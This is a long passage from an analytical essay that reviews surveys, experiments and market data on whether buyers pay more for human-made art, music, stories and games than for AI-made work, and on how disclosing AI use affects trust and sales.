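In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether listeners could tell such songs apart, using Suno songs that ordinary users had posted online. When a human song and an AI song were paired at random, the 308 listeners who passed the attention checks were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar, they were right 66% of the time, probably because they could focus on the voice and the production instead of the style. These percentages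 exclude the more than 40% of answers in which people said that both songs were AI-made, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide, so the listeners were less sure than the scores suggest.

The most widely quoted figure, Deezer's (2025) finding that 97% of people in its survey with Ipsos couldn't tell AI music from human music, is also the weakest. Participants heard three tracks, two of them AI-made. The Independent described the task as picking out the human track, while *97% of people “can’t tell the difference” between AI and human-made music* (Ross, 2025) described it as deciding which tracks were fully AI-generated. Someone guessing would pick the human track a third of the time and sort all three correctly one time in eight. Only 3% succeeded, which is worse than guessing in either case. Listeners who heard no difference should have done better, unless the survey let them decline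 to answer. More likely, many had a definite but mistaken idea of what AI sounds like. The human track came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), and one old rock recording can't represent all human music.

### People think a human made what they like

People who aren't told who made a picture form their own belief about it, and Chen and colleagues used Alexander's data to study how that belief relates to liking. For the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and also judged its origin, they compared each person's judgment of the favourite with how often that person said pictures were human-made in general, and how often everyone else said that particular picture was human-made. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to say that a human had made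 a picture if it was their favourite.

The link between liking a picture best and believing a person made it held for all 50 pictures, and it was about as strong for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). Even with *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture that few people mistook for human work, 22% of those who liked it best thought a person had made it, compared with 9% of everyone else. Among the 1,106 people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed a person had made it.

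These people loved AI pictures without knowing it, even those who said they loathed AI art, and the actual maker made almost no difference. That supports the view that buyers pay for the work. Believers in a human premium can reply that people seem to want their favourites to be human. The link between liking a picture and thinking it human was strongest among those who disliked AI art (24.8 points) and weakest among those who rated it most highly (16.6), as one would expect if believing in a human maker adds to the enjoyment. Porter and Machery's data offer this reply some support. Poems scored 0.81 points higher when the researchers attributed them to named poets than when they attributed them to AI. That is close to the 0.89-point gap between poems that uninformed readers guessed were human and poems they guessed were AI-made. However, the named poets were famous, so part of the 0.81 may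 reflect the prestige of names like Shakespeare.

The data can't settle this because they don't show what causes what. A person may enjoy a picture more because she thinks someone painted it, or she may conclude that someone painted it because it moved her. She may also see a sense of purpose in it that leads to both judgements, or want her answers to agree. Alexander's respondents named a favourite after judging all the pictures, so they could have chosen from those they already thought were human. Porter and Machery's readers rated each poem before guessing its author, but they could have had a hunch about the author before rating it. Their experiment with labels shows that being told who wrote a poem can change its rating, but that effect may not explain the link among readers who had to guess. Neither study changed how much people liked a work to test whether their belief about its maker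 would change too.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would help show whether enjoying a work leads people to believe a human made it, or the belief leads to the enjoyment. People often treat a good mood as information about whatever is in front of them, but stop when someone points out the mood's real cause. Reminding them of an unrelated reason for feeling good should therefore weaken the link if they use their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, and change little if the belief produces the enjoyment.

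A trusted certificate could raise what people are willing to pay if believing in a human maker increases their enjoyment. But if enjoying a work leads people to assume a human made it, a certificate would only confirm what satisfied buyers already believe.

### What a blind test leaves out

One objection is that a blind test can't show whether buyers care about origin, because it hides the origin. A commenter on the journalist Max Read's essay *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* noted that lead and antifreeze taste sweet, and that people might prefer them to a plain cracker if nobody said what they were. The comparison is partly unfair, since AI-generated pictures don't poison anyone, but people can reasonably care about facts that don't harm them, such as whether a painting is a forgery.

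Read himself doubts that the tests are really blind. He argues that people want to prefer human writing, so they guess which passage is human and then favour it. They may choose the smoother passage because they associate smoothness with people. If he is right, tastes will shift as people learn what AI writing sounds like, and clumsy sentences could become attractive as a sign of a human author. His account is one possible explanation of Chen's result, but nobody has yet shown that it is correct.

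Defenders of the view can fairly reply that a blind test only compares quality. If AI novels were plainly worse, buyers would pay more for human ones even without being told who wrote them. Where a blind test finds the two equally good, anything extra that informed buyers pay must be for the origin. That result rules out quality as the reason for a premium, but it doesn't show that the premium is zero. Many real buyers also choose from unlabelled work, much as the participants do. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band, had about a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its origin became known, according to The Jerusalem Post.

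Researchers can show that buyers don't care who made a work only if they tell the buyers who made it. An older music experiment, cited in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), suggests how much that information can change people's preferences. Listeners who didn't know where the songs came from preferred the AI songs 66.7% of the time, while listeners who did know rated the human music 80% higher.

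*Know Your Author* (2026) gives some support to the view that buyers pay for the work, whoever made it. Readers gave short stories average ratings of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were small enough to be chance. But the study had only about 250 readers, and the gap of about 4% between AI-labelled and human-labelled stories is compatible with the 6.2% penalty in Raj's much larger set of experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann's game market is better evidence for this view, because its players spent real money.

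The strongest evidence against this view is how people react when they learn that they preferred AI work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their writers a few weeks after the judging and showed them cases in which they had preferred the AI. One called it "deeply distressing". Another said that "you want to always be picking the person". AI threatens these writers' careers, so ordinary buyers may not react the same way. But in the Deezer survey, 52% of people said they were uncomfortable at not being able to tell AI music from human music, and most of them presumably don't make music for a living.

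People who complain about AI may really be complaining about bad work, which would be consistent with the view that buyers pay for the work, whoever made it. Dibia studied 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that reviewers who suspected AI complained more about shallow content than other critics did. Some seemed to use "AI-generated" to mean generic. Bad work may explain much of the anger at careless books, but it can't explain the reaction of the writers in the interviews, who had judged the AI excerpts to be better before they learned the source. One of the writers said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side", and someone who pays only for the text has no reason to expect that.

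## The case that audiences pay for a person and a promise

The third view of human-made work is that origin matters a great deal when the buyer is paying for access to a particular person's mind, skill or company, but little when the product is anonymous. For example, a reader who wants novels written by people may not care whether a person composed the music in a hotel lift.

The economist Alex Imas (in *What will be scarce?*) expects that as AI makes other things cheap, spending will shift towards a "relational sector" in which the human aspect is part of a product's value. Kelly (2026) argues in *Better Than Free*, a 2008 essay he has updated for AI, that when copies cost nothing, creators must sell what can't be copied, such as trust or a live performance. *The CEO of Patreon blasts AI companies for the ‘bogus excuse’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Patreon's CEO, Jack Conte, also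 expects people to keep enjoying human-made work. His company, through which fans pay creators directly, depends on their doing so.

Imas's sector can include a potter the buyer has never heard of. In the third, narrower view, buyers care which human made the work. Suppose a stranger of equal skill secretly takes over from the maker. A firm that licensed a photograph of a handshake for its brochure loses nothing. But a woman who commissioned a portrait from an artist she has followed for years would feel cheated. Neither human origin nor quality can explain her complaint, because a human still painted the portrait and it is just as good.

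This view is weak because it can explain almost any result. If buyers pay no premium for a human-made game, supporters of the view can say that nobody cared who designed it, and if buyers pay one for a painting, they can say that the painter was the attraction. To test the view, researchers have to sort products by how much they depend on a person before looking at the sales.

### Attachment and the implied promise

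Psychologists call a one-sided attachment to a public figure a parasocial relationship. A man who has listened to the same podcaster for five years knows her jokes, her opinions and the name of her dog, though she has never heard of him. When she reads out an essay about her father, he feels he is learning about someone he knows. If a chatbot wrote the essay, he learns much less about her, even if the sentences are just as good.

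A reader relies on a writer's unspoken promise that the words are her own. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) describes writing as a social act that conveys an author's intention, effort and emotion, and argues that this meaning becomes ambiguous when AI helps with the writing. Joe Hanson, who presents a science series for the American broadcaster PBS, called a trusted relationship with the audience "our currency" in an interview for Randolph's *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*.

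What the promise covers depends on custom. Many readers of a footballer's memoir assume that a ghostwriter helped, and few pop fans expect every singer to have written the song. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, describe a similar theory about online profiles, that people expect minor misrepresentations but not significant ones. By that standard, a novelist keeps her promise if software fixes her commas but probably breaks it if software writes her chapters. Custom hasn't yet settled the many uses in between, so a creator and her fans can honestly disagree about what she promised.

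Some fans are attached to a performer who isn't human. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) studies fans of Neuro-sama, an animated streamer whose words come from a language model. They accept that she is software but choose to treat her as a friend or a daughter. This counts against the idea that attachment requires a human. It fits better with the idea that audiences pay for a promise, since nobody told these fans that she was a person. But if audiences can grow fond of openly artificial characters, human creators can't count on attachment to protect them from AI competitors.

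### Patronage

Patronage is payment meant to support someone, regardless of what the payer gets in return. Kelly believes that audiences want to pay creators, but only if paying is easy, the amount is reasonable and they are certain the money will reach the creator. His main example is Radiohead, which let fans choose what to pay for a download, including nothing. He says they paid about $5 per download. Many readers also pay for Kelly's own two newsletters, which are free.

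Patrons of one named writer are less tempted to leave the giving to others than buyers who want to support human authors in general, because they can see where their money goes and the writer may thank them, as Kelly does. But patrons mainly want the writer to make a living, so they won't necessarily insist that she do all the work herself. They might not mind, for example, if she used AI to draw the cover of her newsletter.

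Patreon has more than 300,000 creators and has paid out over $10 billion since 2013, by its own figures in The Ankler. That works out to about $33,000 per current creator over the whole period. The true average is lower because creators who have left were paid too, and popular creators probably take much of the total. Many subscribers are also buying extra episodes or early access, so not all of the money is patronage. A reader commenting on Kelly's essay thought patronage suited people with huge followings, and said it felt like "a mountain not to be climbed" for someone less known.

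### How much of the price depends on the person

The thought experiment about a secret replacement gives a rough way to sort creative goods. The table lists them from least to most dependent on a particular person.

| Product | What the buyer gets from a particular person | If an equally skilled stranger secretly took over |
|---|---|---|
| Stock images, background music | Nothing beyond the work | The buyer loses nothing |
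| A thriller or game by an unknown maker | Perhaps a style | The buyer loses little |
| A novel or album by a favourite artist | More of a mind the buyer already knows | The fan may enjoy it but has been misled |
| A membership or personal newsletter | Regular contact and a chance to give support | Much of the reason for paying disappears |
| A commission or signed original | That person's own time and hand | The buyer would want a refund |
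| A live performance | The person's presence | The audience would notice and object |

The boundaries are loose because the same song can be background music in a café and a treasured recording at home. Audiences can pay a lot at the personal end even when similar material is free. Tim Ferriss, who republished Kelly's essay, notes that subscribers pay $15 a month for Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter analyzing technology news, and that the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson raised $41.75 million on Kickstarter for four novels.

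None of these success stories isolates the value of the person. Thompson's subscribers may use his analysis at work and be content with an equally good report from a machine. Sanderson's backers could get leather-bound books and boxes of merchandise. Concertgoers also pay for the crowd and a night out. To measure the person's value, a researcher would need to compare what buyers pay for the same item with and without that person's involvement, such as a signed and an unsigned copy of one print.

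Signed copies are also rarer, so even that comparison wouldn't show why people pay more for them. According to Fortune (2026), Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good when they learned that a random group couldn't buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas found that AI involvement sharply reduced this premium because people saw AI-made goods as easy to reproduce. Some of what looks like attachment to an artist may therefore be a taste for owning what others can't have. A dealer could test this by selling AI prints in guaranteed editions of one, and rarity would be the better explanation if they sold for as much as human originals.

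### What disclosure does to trust

If buyers are paying for a person, learning that the person used AI should change what they think of the person as well as the work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested this with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

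Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output, even among participants who often used AI themselves. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a law requiring everyone to disclose wouldn't necessarily protect honest creators.

Schilke and Reimann looked at the reasons in a smaller follow-up, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a letter from its managing director dismissing a colleague. One group learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere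 from close to zero to nearly twice as large.

The people who learned about ChatGPT also found the director's methods less typical, and thought him less committed to his job and less authentic. When Schilke and Reimann controlled for commitment and authenticity, typicality no longer predicted trust. This roughly fits a broken promise, since the director seemed not to have taken the trouble himself. But they measured these impressions without varying them, so distrust could have caused the impressions. People also particularly expect personal care in a dismissal letter. And because the director was a stranger, the experiment can't show whether a loyal fan would react more strongly or be more forgiving.

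Disclosure doesn't always lower trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study in which people who read research abstracts without a disclosure speculated about whether AI had written them. A disclosure ended this speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. Perhaps readers of an abstract want accurate information and don't mind who phrased it, which would fit the third view. Prior suspicion alone is a less convincing explanation, because Dibia reports that trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments whether or not people already suspected AI.

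Schilke told Ober that trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use than when people disclose it themselves. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) includes both losses. In its model, viewers value openly AI-made work at a fraction, *f*, of its underlying quality. If they discover that the creator hid the AI use, that value is multiplied by a second fraction, *k*.

Suppose a video is worth $10 to a viewer who thinks a person made it, *f* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.7. The video is worth $8 if the creator discloses her AI use, and $5.60 if she hides it and the viewer finds out. Hiding it therefore earns more on average than disclosing it if the chance of discovery is below about 45%. For a creator whose audience would feel personally betrayed, *k* might be 0.2. The video would then be worth only $1.60 after discovery, and hiding AI use would earn more only if the chance of discovery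 were below about 24%. She might also lose later sales, which this calculation leaves out. If the third view is right, the creators with the most loyal audiences should therefore have the most to lose by hiding AI use.

### Suspicion in mixed markets

Jakesch and colleagues ran three experiments on whether people trust Airbnb hosts less if they think AI wrote the hosts' profiles. Human hosts had written all the profiles, so only participants' beliefs varied. In the first experiment, 389 people rated ten hosts for trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 100. Some believed the hosts had written their own profiles, and the rest believed AI had written every one. The average rating was 66.64 in both groups.

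In the second experiment, people heard that AI had written some of the profiles but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected AI, the less they trusted the host. Suspicion may lower trust, or people may suspect AI when a host already seems untrustworthy.

The third experiment addressed this problem by using profiles that other people had already sorted into AI-like and human-like. Among participants who thought hosts had written everything, the AI-like profiles scored slightly higher, at 71.1 points against 69.3. Among those told that the set was mixed, the AI-like profiles lost 3.1 points relative to the human-like ones without labels, 4.4 points with labels, and 5.0 points when participants had to guess each profile's origin before rating the host.

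Jakesch and colleagues also report a much larger gap of 16.6 points between hosts whose profiles people judged "definitely human-written" and "definitely AI-generated". But that gap is based on participants' own guesses, so it has the same problem as the second experiment. Three to five points is a better estimate of the effect of suspicion. In the labelled group, trust in the AI-like profiles was 2.4 points lower than among people who thought hosts had written everything, and trust in the human-like profiles was 2.0 points higher. Either difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI labels lowered trust or human labels raised it.

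The first experiment's result probably differed from the others' because participants learn nothing about a host from AI use when every host uses it. When other hosts write their own profiles, using AI looks like a choice. One participant thought it "a bit lazy" and wondered what else such hosts would be lazy about. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists similar losses of trust in chats, online dating and email.

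Most creative markets are now mixed in this way, and Dibia describes Amazon's bookshop as one where any title can come under suspicion. If almost every author used AI, readers might stop holding it against any one of them. Schilke and Reimann, in their article for the University of Arizona, leave open whether the penalty will fade. Lower trust scores also don't measure how much less people would pay.

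### What each view predicts

Some of the evidence so far can't separate all three views. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, players knew nothing about the designers and paid no more for human-designed games. This result counts against a general premium for human origin, but both of the other views would predict it. Raj's experiments, however, favour human origin, at least in ratings, because AI stories scored lower than even those by anonymous human authors. High sales of secretly AI-made work are consistent with all three views as long as buyers believe a person made it, so sales after buyers find out are more informative.

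| Evidence | If human origin earns a premium | If buyers pay for the work | If audiences pay for a person and a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid experiments | People pay more for human work even when the maker is a stranger | Learning the origin doesn't change what people pay | People pay little or nothing extra for a stranger's work, but much more for work by someone they follow |
| Compulsory disclosure | Disclosed AI work of every kind loses sales or sells for less | Sales hold up if quality and price stay the same | Anonymous products lose little, while work sold on a creator's name loses a lot |
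| Undisclosed sales | AI work sells until buyers suspect it, then sales fall | AI work sells on quality and price, before and after buyers find out | Anonymous AI work keeps selling after buyers find out, but work sold on a trusted name doesn't |
| Scandals | Known and unknown makers both lose buyers | People complain, but sales fall only if the work is poor | Creators who seemed to promise their own work lose most, and those who were open about AI lose less |
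| Certificates | Certified work sells for more, especially by unknown makers whom buyers would otherwise doubt | Certificates don't raise prices | A mark that says only "human-made" adds little, while proof that a particular person did the work can add a lot |

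## What people pay with their own money when told who made a work

Experiments with real payments are the most direct test of demand for human work, but they are rare. Researchers sold the ending of a short story in one experiment and playing time on more than 1,600 computer games in another. Neither experiment found that buyers paid more for human work, and a third, with art prints, reportedly had the same result. All three used work by strangers, and none was large enough to rule out a small premium.

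### A short story with two possible authors

In December 2024, Abel and Johnson recruited 654 Americans online and paid them $2.50 each to take part in a study of how people value creative writing. Everyone read a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed fiction writer, and was told they would read an unpublished story representative of his work. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story. The other half were told nothing more, which implied that Brown had written it. Both groups read the same text, which GPT-4 had written in Brown's style.

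The story is about a professor struggling to finish his novel. A student emails him to say that she used AI to come up with ideas for an assignment, and the text breaks off as he starts to reply. To read the ending, participants could offer up to 50 cents from a bonus and up to six minutes of typing out a passage of text. A random draw decided whether the money or the typing would count and how much of it was required. Those who had offered at least that much read the ending and had to give the required amount. The draw set the requirement at one minute of typing, and 542 people had offered enough.

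Asking for work as well as money made sense, because a few cents matter more to some people than to others. The two offers were only moderately correlated, and the label made almost no difference to either. People who thought Brown had written the story offered an average of 18.0 cents and 2.34 minutes of work, while those who thought ChatGPT had written it offered 17.8 cents and 2.30 minutes. The ChatGPT group also spent almost as long reading the first part, about 158 seconds compared with 162 for the Brown group, although slightly fewer of them could remember a detail from it afterwards.

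Their opinions of the story differed much more. The AI label lowered an overall quality index by 0.28 standard deviations. It also lowered ratings of how authentic the narrator sounded and whether the story deserved to appear in a top literary journal by about 0.8 points each, on scales from 0 to 10.

Abel and Johnson then asked people whether they would have offered a different amount if the other kind of author had written the story. Most (61.9%) said no, but 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing. Within that 36.6%, people who had seen the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than people who hadn't, yet the two groups offered about the same amount. The researchers concluded that many consumers seem "unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are", in an article quoted by Bowdoin College's Tom Porter in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025).

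That may be true, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. If the AI label affected payment only by lowering people's opinion of the story, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should have reduced offers by about 1.3 cents. The margin of error on the difference in offers was about 2.5 cents either way. An experiment of this size would usually miss an effect that small, so people may have paid in line with their opinions.

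Readers also received the offers midway through the story, when some may have wanted to know what the professor does next regardless of who wrote it. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their result may not apply to people deciding whether to start an AI-written story. The story's subject, AI and writing, could also have weakened the comparison by making some readers doubt that Brown wrote it.

### Games designed by people and by AI

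Conlon and Schwardmann ran their game market in the summer of 2026, with 1,025 participants in three studies. In the first, 296 people designed games and then bought each other's. Every game began as a plain black-and-white version of a familiar type, such as falling blocks. Participants could send an AI coding agent three messages on how to improve the game, and they tested the result after each one. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one paragraph of instructions for the same coding agent and could not test or revise anything.

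In the second study, 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals made games under the same rules as the amateurs. In the third, 549 new people acted only as buyers. They chose from 503 games by the professionals, 388 by the amateurs and 297 by the AI.

Buyers tried each game and the plain version it came from, then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to spend at least a minute playing the improved game instead of the plain one. In the first study, they would pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human ones. Even 37 cents for a minute of play is about twice what an American cinema charges per minute. Buyers would also pay more for the AI's games than for the professionals', though by a smaller margin, and they rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. Before they saw what the AI could do, the amateur designers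 predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals predicted 17 cents more.

The 10-cent gap in the first study doesn't show whether buyers valued human design. If they thought the AI's games were worth 20 cents more to play, but would pay 10 cents extra for a game because a person had designed it, the AI's games would still sell for 10 cents more. *The Creativity of AI* has the same problem. In that study, people bid for commissioned drawings and for versions of them made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. Bids were higher for the AI's landscapes, but that could be because people preferred those pictures.

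To separate the two, Conlon and Schwardmann compared buyers who knew who had designed each game with "blind" buyers who didn't. If buyers valued human design, the AI's lead should have been smaller among the informed buyers. The table shows the calculation for the first study, with average prices estimated from the published results by assuming the two groups were about the same size.

| First study | Blind buyers | Informed buyers |
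|---|---|---|
| AI-designed games | about 51 cents | about 43 cents |
| Human-designed games | about 39 cents | about 35 cents |
| The AI's lead | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents |

The AI's lead was 4.3 cents smaller among informed buyers, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Informed buyers offered less than blind buyers for both kinds of game, and the difference was larger for the AI's games. So if the 4.3 cents is real, it looks more like an AI penalty than a human premium. Blind buyers were told only that each game came from "another participant's survey", so many may have assumed that a person had designed it. In that case, learning that the designer was human would have told them little.

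Across all the studies, buyers who weren't told who designed the games paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones, while buyers who were told paid 6.0 cents more. Knowing the designer therefore shifted prices by just 0.8 cents in favour of human work. This figure combines the premium for human work and the penalty for AI work. Inattention can't explain why it is so small, because informed buyers in the third study were right 92.8% of the time when asked who had designed a game.

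The third study also tested whether people would pay to support a human designer. One informed group learned that the designer of each human game would receive whatever amount the buyer stated, and the other learned that the designer's pay wouldn't change. Buyers in the first group could give a designer an extra ten cents by overstating a game's value by that amount, which would cost them only about half a cent on average. Yet the researchers found no difference between the groups. Some buyers may not have noticed this opportunity, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that shoppers will pay more to keep unknown artists in work.

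### How large a premium the experiments could have missed

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that there is no premium or that the experiment was too small to find one. For the games, the reported p-value of 0.79 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 cents less for human work to 7 cents more. Human-designed games sold for about 36 cents, so the researchers could have missed a premium of nearly a fifth. The first study alone is compatible with a premium of 13 cents, or about a third.

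For the short story, the interval runs from 2.8 cents more for the human author to 2.3 cents more for the AI. The average offer was 18 cents, so the human advantage could be as large as 15%. A crude average of the two experiments gives a human advantage of about 2%, with an upper limit of about 12%.

Even that upper limit is far below the difference people report when no money is involved. An effect close to the 62% gap that Horton found between AI-labelled and human-labelled paintings would have been obvious in either paid experiment. The paid experiments used stories and games rather than paintings, but the difference in medium is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy.

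However, the paid experiments can't rule out a premium as small as the 8% that some shoppers paid for Fair Trade coffee. An 8% premium would be 3 cents on a game and 1.4 cents on the end of the story, both well within the margin of error. Conlon and Schwardmann would have needed roughly eight times as many buyers to have a good chance of detecting one that size. So the evidence counts against a large premium for work by strangers, but there could still be a small one.

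The small stakes make the lack of a premium more convincing in one respect, because people who wouldn't favour human work when it cost them only a cent or two probably wouldn't do so for several dollars. But people may also answer carelessly when so little is at stake, which would make a small premium harder to detect.

### What the game buyers were choosing between

The biggest limitation of the game experiment is that an AI agent wrote the code even for the "human" games. In the first study, the label described the designer as a participant "who worked with an AI, just like you did". So buyers were choosing between AI with human direction and AI without it. Someone who would pay extra for a game that a small team programmed and drew by hand might have seen little difference between the two kinds of game.

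The experiment is still relevant because a growing share of commercial work is made this way. Conlon and Schwardmann's result suggests that buyers won't pay much for the same kind of contribution from an illustrator who generates images from careful instructions and sells them as human-directed. We can learn less from it about a novelist who writes every sentence.

Buyers also never saw the designers' names, faces or earlier work. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers who were familiar with the makers might show a preference that the labels didn't bring out. They expect their results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

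The experiment found no clear premium for human work, even though some of its other features should have favoured it. Buyers in the first study came from the same pool of people as the designers and had just spent most of an hour designing games themselves, so they knew how much thought it took. Many informed buyers also judged human and AI games one after the other, and in the ratings research summarised by Columbia Business School, seeing AI art first made human art seem more creative.

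A minute of play is also an odd thing to buy, because buyers couldn't keep the game, show it to anyone or give it away. That rules out several reasons people might want human work. In the first study, 71.5% of the designers were willing to pay for a personal link to their own game so that they could play it later or share it with friends. The average offer was 32 cents, nearly as much as strangers offered to play the game. This isn't a human premium in the usual sense, since the designers were paying for a connection to something they had made. But it shows that participants in the same market would pay for a personal connection when they had one.

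### The Newcastle auctions

Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker, economists at Newcastle University, have tested a product that buyers could keep. In September 2024 they registered *Valuing AI Art*, a plan to auction small art prints to 240 students under the same bidding rules as the team's 2026 plan. Each student would get a budget of around £10 to £15 and bid for ten prints, one after another. Only one auction, picked at random afterwards, would count, and its winner would take the print home.

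The plan divided the students into four groups. Two would bid on human-made pictures and two on AI-made ones, and only one group in each pair would know whether a person or AI had made them. The uninformed groups provide the baseline that the 2026 plan lacks. The researchers expected to find both a human premium and an AI penalty.

Judging by the title of the 2025 working paper *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, students bidding for something they could hang on a wall didn't offer more for human-made work. So the lack of a premium in the game experiment probably wasn't just because buyers had nothing to take home.

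But the auctions had weaknesses too. With 60 students in each group and the spread in bids that the team later reported, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be about 80p either way, which could be a substantial part of the price of a print the size of a large postcard. Separating the premium for a human label from the penalty for an AI label is even harder. In an online survey, other people who saw the pictures without labels put the chance of a human maker at 56% on average. If the students were equally unsure, a human label could have raised that estimate only from 56% to 100%, so its effect on bids would be about half the full gap between human and AI work.

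The researchers also chose human-made pictures that were in the public domain, unsigned and not recognisable as famous works. This was sensible, because a well-known name would have made it impossible to measure the value of human origin by itself. But a student who paid more for one of these prints couldn't have identified the artist, and the artist would have received nothing. The auctions therefore tested whether having any human maker adds value, and left out most of what people might pay for in a particular artist's work.

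The team planned a larger round for June and July 2026, with 1,068 members of the British public. According to *Valuing AI Art*, the new auctions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 58p. Some of the human-made images would come from living art students, who agreed to let the researchers resell their work. Despite the earlier result, the team again predicted lower bids for AI-made items.

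Later in July, Hamburg University of Technology announced *A Silver Lining?* (2026), a working paper on "two domains" by the original team and Timo Heinrich. Its title replaces the 2025 paper's flat "no" with a question, which is a reason not to treat the results of the first auctions as the team's final conclusion.

### When a label might change what people pay

The three experiments differ in what they sold, but have more in common than the range of products suggests.

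| | What people paid for | What they knew about the human maker | Could they keep it? | Effect of the label on payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and Johnson | The end of a short story | A name and a short biography | No | 0.2 cents on an offer of 18 cents |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | At least a minute of a computer game | Nothing personal | No | 0.8 cents on a price of about 36 cents |
| Newcastle auctions, 2024 | A small art print | Nothing personal | Yes | "Indifference", according to the researchers |

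In all three, people had read half the story, tried the game or looked at the print before they named a price, so they could judge the work for themselves. Someone choosing a novel online usually knows much less, perhaps only the cover, the description and a few reviews. A human label might then affect what they pay by changing how good they expect the book to be. A label that didn't change what people paid in these experiments could therefore still have some effect in a bookshop, especially for little-known authors.

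To affect demand, a label also has to change what people believe about who made the work. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI-made image, and varied whether the image had a label or credit. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. Many people didn't remember where the image had come from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-made. People who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real.

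That could show what labels would do if people noticed and trusted them. But the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random, and readers who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures. News is also a special case because readers rely on its photographs as evidence that something happened, and people don't use computer games that way. Better labels wouldn't have changed the game result, since informed buyers already knew who had designed each game.

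People in these experiments also made their purchases in private. Abel and Johnson point out that people may pay more for human stories when others can see them do it, to show what they value. People might also pay more for human-made gifts, because someone choosing a wedding present has to think about how it will look to the couple. None of the three experiments asked people to buy for someone else.

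Rarity may also matter. Imas and Mandel found that AI involvement reduced what people would pay for exclusivity, which suggests that human origin may be worth more when only a few people can own the item. A story ending, a browser game and a print of a public-domain picture are all easy to copy. No one has yet run this kind of auction with original paintings, which are hard to copy.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns whether buyers value human origin more when they already follow the creator. Jason Brown had a name and a reputation, but a short biography can't create the attachment a reader forms over several books. Researchers could test this without deceiving anyone by having an illustrator draw one set of prints and generate another with AI. They could auction both sets to her followers and to people who had never heard of her, and tell half of each group which prints were drawn.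 If human origin matters only when buyers know the creator, this information should raise her followers' bids for the drawn prints relative to the generated ones, but not change the strangers' bids.

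## What happens to sales when AI use must be disclosed

Since 2023, some online stores have required sellers to say whether they used AI. Sales under these rules are a tougher test of demand than an auction for a minute of play, because ordinary customers are spending their own money on things they chose. But the labels aren't randomly assigned. Labelled works often differ from unlabelled ones in quality, budget and maker, and those differences may explain a gap in sales.

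### Kickstarter before and after its rule

Kickstarter is a website where people pay in advance for projects such as board games, comics, gadgets and films, usually in return for the finished product. On 29 August 2023 it began requiring creators to state whether and how they had used AI to develop, design or promote a project. Their statement appears on the project's page under the heading "Use of AI", and Kickstarter may suspend a project if its creator doesn't disclose AI use properly.

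In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) used the rule to estimate what disclosure costs. They collected 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024 and searched their titles and descriptions for 132 terms, from "neural network" to the names of chatbots. About 15% of the projects contained at least one of these terms and were counted as AI-related.

A difference-in-differences study measures the gap between what AI-related projects and other projects raised before the rule, then measures it again afterwards. If the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, any change in it is the effect of the rule. Using both comparisons means that a bad year across Kickstarter, or a long-standing difference between the two groups, isn't mistaken for an effect of the rule.

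After adjusting for differences such as category, funding goal and the creator's record, AI-related projects raised about 25% more than others before the rule and about 25% less afterwards. If a comparable ordinary project raised $1,000 in both years, an AI-related one would have raised about $1,250 before the rule and about $750 after it. This 39.8% fall in funds is the study's main result. The number of backers fell by 23.9%. AI-related projects also became 5.7 percentage points less likely to reach their funding goal, and Kickstarter pays creators nothing if they miss it.

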